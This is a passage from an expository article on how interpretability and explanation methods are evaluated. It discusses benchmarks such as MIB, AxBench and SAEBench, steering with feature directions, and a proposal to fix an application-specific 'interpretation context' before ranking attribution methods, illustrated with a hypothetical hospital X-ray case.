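*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach and keeps the test fixed. Each prompt has a predetermined counterpart that supplies the replacement values, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the prompts. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, run on four language models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B.

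Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that no method's result depends on one convenient cut-off. They combine the scores in two ways. The area under the curve of scores is larger for circuits that perform the task well, while the area between the curve and 100% is smaller for circuits that behave like the full model. A circuit that scores 150% does very well on the first measure but has an error of 50 points on the second.

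The ranking of methods can change depending on which of the two measures is used. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, a method that selects individual neurons ranked first of eight on performance but sixth on similarity to the model. Mueller and colleagues also build the circuits differently for each measure, using the parts with the highest scores for performance and those with the largest absolute scores for similarity.

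Several of the methods tested are closely related to image attribution methods. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the logit difference. This is the gradient multiplied by x − x′, with the second prompt as the reference. Another version averages the gradient over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does.

The reference again has to suit the test. The table shows the similarity error for IOI on GPT-2. The last column instead shows how well each method separates the edges of a known IOI circuit from the other edges in a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

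| Method | Reference during the search | Error on GPT-2 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Second prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching | Average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching | Learned value | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Patching every edge in turn | Second prompt | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | None | 0.42 | 0.71 |
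| Random scores | None | 0.75 | 0.44 |

On GPT-2, using the second prompt as the reference cuts the error by 90%. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this because the search then resembles the test. On the known circuit, using the average instead does slightly better. Patching every edge in turn has the lowest error on GPT-2 but does worse than random scores on the known circuit. This may be partly because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples. The small model with the known circuit is only one artificial case, and a gap of 0.05 may be due to chance, but the table gives little reason to think the GPT-2 ranking reflects how well methods recover the true circuit.

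*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more data. It ran four circuit finders 30 times on each of 14 tasks and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Even then, the more faithful circuit sometimes reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new inputs. Comparing circuits with random ones is too lenient a test to help, since in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

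### Swapping one concept between prompts

MIB's other track tests feature directions. In one task, the model adds 17 and 25, and the researcher looks for the directions that hold the carried 1. To test candidate directions, the researcher takes the values along them from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and inserts those values into the run on 17 + 25. If the directions hold only the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

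Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses these labelled swaps to train its directions. SAEs and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, learn theirs without labels. Mueller and colleagues use the swaps only to select which features to exchange when they test these two methods and the model's ordinary neurons. The table shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

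| Features | Position of the correct answer, Gemma-2 | A city's continent, Gemma-2 | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| PCA | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| SAE | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

This is a fair way to compare SAE features with neurons, because both get the same labels for the same purpose. The SAE features do no better. The comparison between SAEs and DAS is less even, because DAS trains its directions to succeed at the swap and is then scored on new examples of the same swap, much as BEE tuned its maps to the test that would rank them. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat DAS as a ceiling for the unsupervised methods. They didn't search exhaustively for the best settings for any method, so better tuning could change the gaps.

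A high score for DAS also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction, since training could find one that affects the answer only when someone intervenes on it. More flexible methods increase this risk. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a contest based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from features that are non-linear functions of the activations.

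The choice of layer matters here, as it does for Grad-CAM. When the target is the answer itself rather than its position, DAS averages 88 across layers on Gemma-2 and the whole vector averages 63, but at their best layers the whole vector scores 100 and DAS scores 94. Swapping the whole vector at a layer that already contains the finished answer will carry the answer over, but it doesn't show which part of the vector holds the answer.

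### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares feature directions with ordinary ways of controlling a language model. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model wrote 144 labelled examples for each concept.

The benchmark has two tests. Detection measures how often a text that contains the concept gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Steering changes the model's activations while it responds to an instruction. A language model then gives the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combine the ratings with the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the combined score 0.

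| Method | Use of the labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a few added weights | Training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, introduced with AxBench | Training | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Training | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | Selection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
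| Linear probe | Training | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, is almost the best detector and one of the worst methods for steering, so how good a direction is depends on what it's used for. Prompting is the best method for steering, but asking a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't explain how the model represents the bridge. Prompting belongs in a comparison of ways to control a model, but its success at steering isn't evidence that it explains the model better.

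The detection test also includes two image methods, applied to a classifier trained on the model's activations. Integrated Gradients scored 0.426 and input times gradient scored 0.246, so far below 0.5 that it must usually have ranked texts the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of its final scores would have raised its result to 0.754, better than the plain SAE.

### Did labelled and unlabelled methods get the same task?

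This difference in supervision has no close parallel among image attribution methods. Integrated Gradients and LRP both explain a class score that the network already computes, and neither needs examples of the concept it should find.

In AxBench, the supervised methods had to find a direction that matches a description. The SAE had already found its direction, and a language model then wrote the description and might have misunderstood the direction. A low SAE score could mean a bad direction or a bad description. In the row with labelled selection, Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the SAE feature. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection came from the descriptions. Steering didn't improve, perhaps because they chose features for detecting the concept rather than producing it.

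In another way, the task favoured the SAE. Wu and colleagues took all the concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, so every concept supposedly had a matching SAE direction. But the benchmark doesn't test whether an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason for training one. Supervised methods can't do that, because someone has to specify the concept in advance.

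Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to give SAEs a better chance. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, removed features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA's steering score but scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen question the comparison with prompting because the model was trained to follow instructions.

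Their result shows that poor descriptions and poor selection had held SAEs back. It doesn't show that SAEs are nearly as good as LoRA for any given concept, because the procedure keeps only concepts for which the SAE has a promising feature. They also appear to have taken LoRA's score from AxBench, where LoRA was tested on a different set of concepts. This is a sensible test for someone who can choose freely among the available features, but AxBench is closer to what someone needs when they have to steer one particular concept.

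### How strong should the intervention be?

A heat map only has to be read, but a steering method intervenes on the model, so someone must choose how strongly to steer. The concept doesn't appear if the steering is too weak, and the model stops following instructions if it is too strong.

Wu and colleagues add the direction to the activations, multiplied by a factor and by the largest activation recorded for that concept. For each method and concept, they try 14 factors on five instructions, keep the best and test it on five others, so every steering method gets the same number of trials. But the factors aren't scaled in quite the same way, because the largest activation comes from a public database for SAEs and from AxBench's own texts for the other methods. The same 14 factors may therefore cover a useful range for one method and miss it for another. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor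 to choose, so their lead doesn't come from this search.

Jørgensen and Hansen set the feature's activation to a fixed value instead. An activation of 30 becomes 100 if it is fixed at 100, but 130 if 100 is added. They try 20 values for each feature with 20 instructions. They present choosing a value for each feature as an improvement on AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. However, Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept. If that is right, the better results must come from the features, the fixed values or the larger search.

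### Can the tests recognise a trained SAE?

Researchers also compare SAEs with one another, usually using a collection of tests called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked how much the scores vary when a test is repeated on the same SAE, whether they match the truth on artificial data, and whether they distinguish different stages of training. Two of the tests failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends dropping them. Even the most reliable test was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

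*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If a new SAE beats an old one by 0.03 on either of the first two tests, the improvement is therefore no larger than the gap between trained and partly random SAEs.

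## Would fixing the interpretation context for each application make comparisons fair?

The better tool, whether a sparse autoencoder or a linear probe, depends on the question its user wants to answer. The same is true of methods that produce heat maps. Fixing an interpretation context would require a team to specify that question and its conditions before comparing any methods.

### The argument and its weak points

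The case for doing this has four steps:

1. An explanation answers a question about a model.
2. Which question matters depends on the application.
3. A score can rank two methods only if both answer the same question.
4. A team must therefore fix the question, and the conditions that go with it, before it ranks methods.

The opening claim describes how explanations should work, but many methods were designed without a stated question to answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that LIME's designers never defined which features it should highlight, so the procedure became the definition of importance. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences. It classified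 77% as proposing a new method but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's classifications matched those of human readers in 88% of 25 spot checks. A team can still choose a question for a method that has none, but it has to work out for itself whether the output answers that question.

A feature that helps a model without being informative itself shows most clearly that the question depends on the application. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a model must recover a quantity Y from two features, X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y. The best model adds the features, which cancels X₂. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the output is −2 + 3 = 1. Input times gradient credits X₁ with −2 and X₂ with 3, so the feature unrelated to Y gets the larger credit. Age could play the role of X₂ in medicine.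 If a disease affects blood pressure but is equally common at all ages, a model may still use age because normal blood pressure depends on it.

A developer who wants to drop unused features should trust the credit of 3, because the model fails without X₂. The same credit would mislead a physician who wants to know which measurements are associated with the disease. A regulator who sees credit for a protected attribute, such as sex, can't tell whether the model exploits the attribute or uses it to cancel an irrelevant effect on other features. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can serve all three.

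They also count this example against deletion tests. Setting X₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to −2, so a deletion test would confirm that X₂ matters. That result is right for the developer's question and misleading only if someone uses it to answer the physician's, because changing X₂ in the real world would also change X₁. If X₂ rose to 5, X₁ would fall to −4 and the output would stay at 1. A context should therefore state whether "removing" a feature means editing only the input or changing the patient.

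"Application" also needs to mean something narrower than the field in which people use the model. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 specialists in explainable AI to rate 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Each specialist rated the qualities for up to six purposes within one of five fields: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The table shows the average ratings for five of the qualities and four of the purposes.

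| Quality | Improving the model | Assessing its abilities | Supporting decisions | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Compactness | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.03 |

The relative importance of the qualities changed with the purpose but not significantly with the field. The published test statistic and p-value for the effect of purpose don't match, but either would be significant. With about seven specialists per field, the study could easily have missed a difference between fields. It also recorded opinions, not how well people worked with explanations. In a second survey, 32 crowd workers with financial investments gave broadly similar ratings. Both groups rated faithfulness highest overall, so most contexts would probably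 include some test of it.

Methods need a shared question when a test compares their maps with the network's behaviour. When Mamalakis and colleagues changed the reference, they changed what their climate maps explained, so no such test could show which map was more accurate. But methods don't need a shared question when a test measures what people do with the maps. If radiologists catch more of a network's errors with the plain gradient than with Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient is better for catching errors, even though the two methods measure different things. The radiologists' task replaces the shared question as the basis for comparison. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend tests like this, which measure performance on a task rather than whether people find an explanation plausible.

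Researchers must set the terms of a comparison before ranking the methods because, as Wickstrøm and colleagues showed, someone who can search a test's settings can often find some that favour a chosen method. This rule applies only to comparing methods. Haufe and colleagues want designers to start from a formal problem too, while Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that researchers may start anywhere, as long as definitions, tests and uses fit together in the end.

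The question also doesn't determine some settings, such as LIME's number of segments, so a team has to choose these by convention or try several values.

### A context for one hospital

A hypothetical hospital has a network that scores each chest X-ray for collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a thin tube that shows up on later X-rays. If many of the training images came from treated patients, the network may have learned to recognise the tube. The hospital wants to use the network to decide which emergency X-rays a radiologist should read first, but those patients don't have drains yet.

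| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Decision and user | The imaging team will decide whether the network may sort emergency X-rays. Its radiologists will read the maps. |
| Question | How much do the drain, the lungs and the rest of the image each raise the score above that of healthy patients? |
| Model | The version in use, with its exact weights |
| Output and layer | The collapsed-lung score before its conversion to a probability, traced back to the pixels |
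| Reference | 50 X-rays of healthy patients without drains, from the same machine |
| Permitted adjustments | Any settings, and any rewriting of the network that leaves the score unchanged. Maps keep their signs, and software adds up the credit in each region. |
| Tuning budget | 30 configurations per method |
| Data | 100 X-rays for tuning and 200 from other patients for the final test, all without drains |
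| Scoring test | An engineer edits a drain into each X-ray. The extra credit on the drain should equal the rise in the score. |

For the scoring test, the team runs each method before and after the edit and compares the credit it gives the drain's pixels. If the edit raises the score from 2.5 to 4.0, their credit should rise by 1.5. A method that adds only 1.1 has an error of 0.4. Haufe and colleagues recommend data with known answers and mention brain scans with added artificial lesions. They warn that such data can expose a bad method but only partly validate a good one, because no artificial dataset covers every real situation.

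The test uses the convention that the drain gets full credit for any rise in the score that depends on it. If the network responds to the drain only in combination with something in the lung, a Shapley method would split the rise between the two, and the test would count the lung's share as an error. The convention makes sense for this decision because emergency patients have no drain, and the team needs to know how much of the score would disappear without one.

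The closest published document for medical imaging is a card that Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though they write in their own names. The card describes the explanation method, its context of use (the audience, the task and the model), its limitations and the way somebody validated it. It then reports scores for four criteria in a fixed order:

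1. Consistency: whether the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly, for example through a lower radiation dose.
2. Plausibility: whether it highlights what an expert would highlight.
3. Fidelity: whether it reflects how the model works.
4. Usefulness: whether it helps medical staff do the task better or faster.

Lago and colleagues set no pass marks because they think each application must justify its own. They tried the first three criteria on a lesion detector, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records the effect, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which shows the main pattern in a layer's activations.

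The fixed order would be a mistake for the hospital. Lago and colleagues want methods to pass the tests that take fewer resources before medical staff spend time on them, so a method that fails on plausibility would not be tested further. But if the network relies on the drain, a correct map highlights the drain, and a radiologist would call it implausible. Lago and colleagues recognize this danger and describe a flawed classifier that reads patient information in the background of an image, for which a faithful map would score badly on plausibility. A team looking for such flaws should test fidelity first and treat an implausible map as a possible sign of one.

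### Which methods the hospital would compare

| Method | Admitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP | Yes | They can measure from each healthy X-ray in turn, and the team can average the results. |
| Occlusion, LIME | Yes, with a change | They must fill hidden regions from the healthy X-rays instead of with a plain colour. |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | No | They describe the effect of tiny changes, not the difference from a healthy patient. |
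| Input times gradient, LRP with the ε-rule | No | Their formulas measure from an input of zeros. |
| Grad-CAM | No | It explains only the last layers, and its cells are too coarse to separate a thin tube from the lung behind it. |

A different question would produce a different list, and for some questions the list would be empty. For example, a regulator might ask whether the network treats women unfairly. Haufe and colleagues argue that current attribution methods can't answer this, because the answer depends on how sex relates to the disease and to the other features, and the methods analyze only the model. Recommending real changes to a patient's treatment is hard for a similar reason. According to research they cite, even finding the smallest change that would produce a desired output generally requires complete knowledge of what causes what in the data, which observation alone can't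 provide. Writing the question down would at least keep a team from ranking methods when none of them can answer it.

### A ranking made for one application

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, follow a similar procedure in climate science. They trained two networks, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network, to identify the decade of yearly temperature maps from 40 simulations covering 1920 to 2080. They propose that researchers choose an explanation method by deciding which properties the task requires, scoring every method on those properties, and picking the one with the best scores or ranks.

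Their tests use different scales, so they convert each result to a skill score:

S = (q − qᵣ)/(q* − qᵣ)

Here q is the method's result, qᵣ is a random map's result and q* is a perfect result. If a random map gets 0.4, a perfect one gets 1 and the method gets 0.7, the method's skill is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is halfway between random and perfect.

Bommer and colleagues fixed many of the conditions. They used a reference of zeros for both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which represents the average climate because of how they prepared the data. They used published defaults for most settings, except in two methods that add noise to the network's weights, where they limited the noise so that accuracy fell by no more than 5%.

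On the perceptron, all nine methods were about equally robust, with skill scores between 0.85 and 0.93. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP's z-rule, which counts positive and negative contributions alike, were the most faithful, with skill scores of up to 0.6. The plain gradient and its smoothed variants were less faithful but responded more strongly when Bommer and colleagues randomized the network's weights. They decided that their task required robustness, faithfulness, concise maps and a response to randomized weights, and selected LRP with the z-rule.

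The choice of the z-rule is less specific than it looks, since Bommer and colleagues describe it as theoretically equivalent to input times gradient. They also didn't fix which question the explanations should answer. Plain gradients measure sensitivity, while the winning methods measure contributions, and they explain that methods measuring contributions score better on faithfulness tests. Gradient methods had negative skill on one of their two faithfulness tests. Requiring faithfulness therefore favoured the contribution methods from the start, whereas requiring only a response to randomized weights would have favoured the gradient methods. They recommend running SmoothGrad alongside LRP, which is sensible for someone who wants to know about both sensitivity and contributions.

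A context can also contain a mistake. For the localization tests, Bommer and colleagues assumed that the network would rely on a region of the North Atlantic where the simulations show cooling. Every method scored poorly, and they suspect that the region was the wrong one or the wrong size. A team in this position should be able to correct its context, as long as it publishes the original version and the scores that led to the change.

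### Would the results help anyone else?

If every hospital writes its own context, each ranking may apply only to that hospital. The climate study gives some reason for concern, because LRP's αβ-rule had the best localization skill on the perceptron and the second-worst on the convolutional network, although both networks did the same task on the same data.

Other results did carry over. On both networks, the methods that measure contributions were generally more faithful, and the gradient methods responded better to randomized weights. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* therefore proposes testing the technical parts of an explanation system separately from the way people use it, much as software engineers test components before a whole program. For example, engineers could check once whether LIME fits its linear model correctly, and each hospital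 would then only need to test how its own radiologists read the maps. This would save work, but some technical results also depend on the network, since a sample size that was enough for LIME on one classifier was too small on another.

Teams could also share templates. If the purpose matters more than the field, as the survey by Liao and colleagues suggests, a hospital and a bank that both audit a model could start from the same list of tests and change only the data and the reference. The survey is weak support for this because it included so few specialists per field, so somebody would have to try sharing templates to see if it works.

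### Can the author of the context pick the winner?

The hospital's scoring test has a subtle flaw that can guarantee occlusion a perfect result. Suppose occlusion uses a patch with exactly the shape of the drain and fills it with pixels from a healthy X-ray. The X-rays before and after the edit differ only inside that shape, so filling it makes them identical. Say both then score 2.2. Occlusion assigns the drain 4.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 after the edit and 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3 before it. The difference is 1.5, exactly the rise in the score. The two match in this way for every image and every network.

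Whoever wrote this test decided which method would win, perhaps without noticing. Occlusion does measure what the drain adds to the score, so the result isn't wrong. But anyone who already suspects that the drain affects the score can edit one into an X-ray and measure the change without an attribution method. Maps are more useful for finding influences that nobody has thought of, and the test doesn't check whether they can do that. A better test would insert several kinds of object, such as tubes, labels and pacemaker wires, without telling the people who tune the methods which ones.

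Registering the context would also help. Before running any method, the team would deposit a dated copy and state what result would count as a tie. In the climate study, Bommer and colleagues list the properties their task requires after they present the scores, so readers can't check whether they chose those properties before seeing the scores.

Registration can't stop an author from choosing a test they already know suits a particular method. People who prefer the rival methods should therefore see the context before the team registers it, and each entry should come with a reason that refers to the decision. "We use healthy X-rays because the alternative to a collapsed lung is a healthy one" meets this requirement, but "Integrated Gradients is usually run this way" doesn't, because it refers only to how the method is normally used. Haufe and colleagues note that nobody can formally prove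 that a formal problem matches what its users wanted, and they suggest that people from several professions agree on it.

### What one fixed setting can hide

A small change to the registered terms may change which method wins. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, showed that changing the explanation method can change a ranking of networks. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with most of each network frozen and then with more of its layers free to change. They compared the maps before and after the second phase on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times. The table shows how much the highlighted regions overlapped, where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

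| Network | Layer-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.451 |

InceptionV3 appears to have the most stable explanations under Layer-CAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting warn that a manufacturer could report only the result that suits its product. They say there is no agreed way to match methods to networks, so choosing one method carefully is not enough. They want papers that claim stable explanations to use at least two methods with different mathematics, or to limit the claim to the method used. They also want regulators to record which method a medical device uses and to require new tests if the manufacturer changes it.

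The experiment is limited because Layer-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are closely related, and Elangovan and Ting used a single threshold to decide which pixels counted as highlighted. More importantly, the second phase of training changed the networks. A map that changes along with its network may be correct, so a high overlap isn't necessarily a good sign. Still, the choice of method clearly affected the ranking, and a context that allowed only one of the two methods would have hidden this.

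The hospital can reduce the danger by registering several equally reasonable contexts. It could draw three samples of 50 healthy X-rays and allow either 10 or 30 configurations per method, which gives six comparisons. If SHAP has the lowest error in all six, the team can recommend it with some confidence. If it leads in only four, the team should report which entries in the context changed the result.

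The variations must not change the question being asked. Three different samples of healthy patients can all be used to ask how this patient differs from a healthy one. Using a sample of patients with pneumonia would change the question to how this patient differs from someone with pneumonia, and averaging the results from both kinds of sample would not answer either question.

The team also has to register how it will combine the results. In the table, InceptionV3 has the higher average overlap, but Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 because its score barely depends on the method. They propose that benchmarks penalize variance across methods, which is about 0.0045 for InceptionV3 and 0.00002 for DenseNet201. Variance alone would be a poor criterion, because a network that scored 0.1 with every method would have zero variance.

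### Methods that cannot meet the conditions

The hospital's terms exclude Grad-CAM and the most common rule of LRP, two of the best-known approaches. Their supporters could object that a comparison without them has little value.

Exclusion only means that a method doesn't answer the written question. Listing the excluded methods and the reasons in the published result should keep readers from mistaking exclusion for a verdict on the methods. The greater risk is that an excluded method would have been the most useful one. A blurry Grad-CAM map that highlights the area near the drain might make a radiologist suspicious sooner than a precise table of credits would, even though the map doesn't show how many points the drain contributes.

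The hospital could test this by comparing all the methods on the same practical task. An engineer would train several networks, some of which rely on drains or labels, and radiologists would try to identify the faulty ones using maps from different methods. The test could include any method, whatever its reference or layer. Such studies cost more than a scoring test and are harder to interpret. Haufe and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations didn't improve the joint performance of people and models, and one in which people accepted the model's recommendation whether or not it was right. The study would therefore also need a group of radiologists working without maps.
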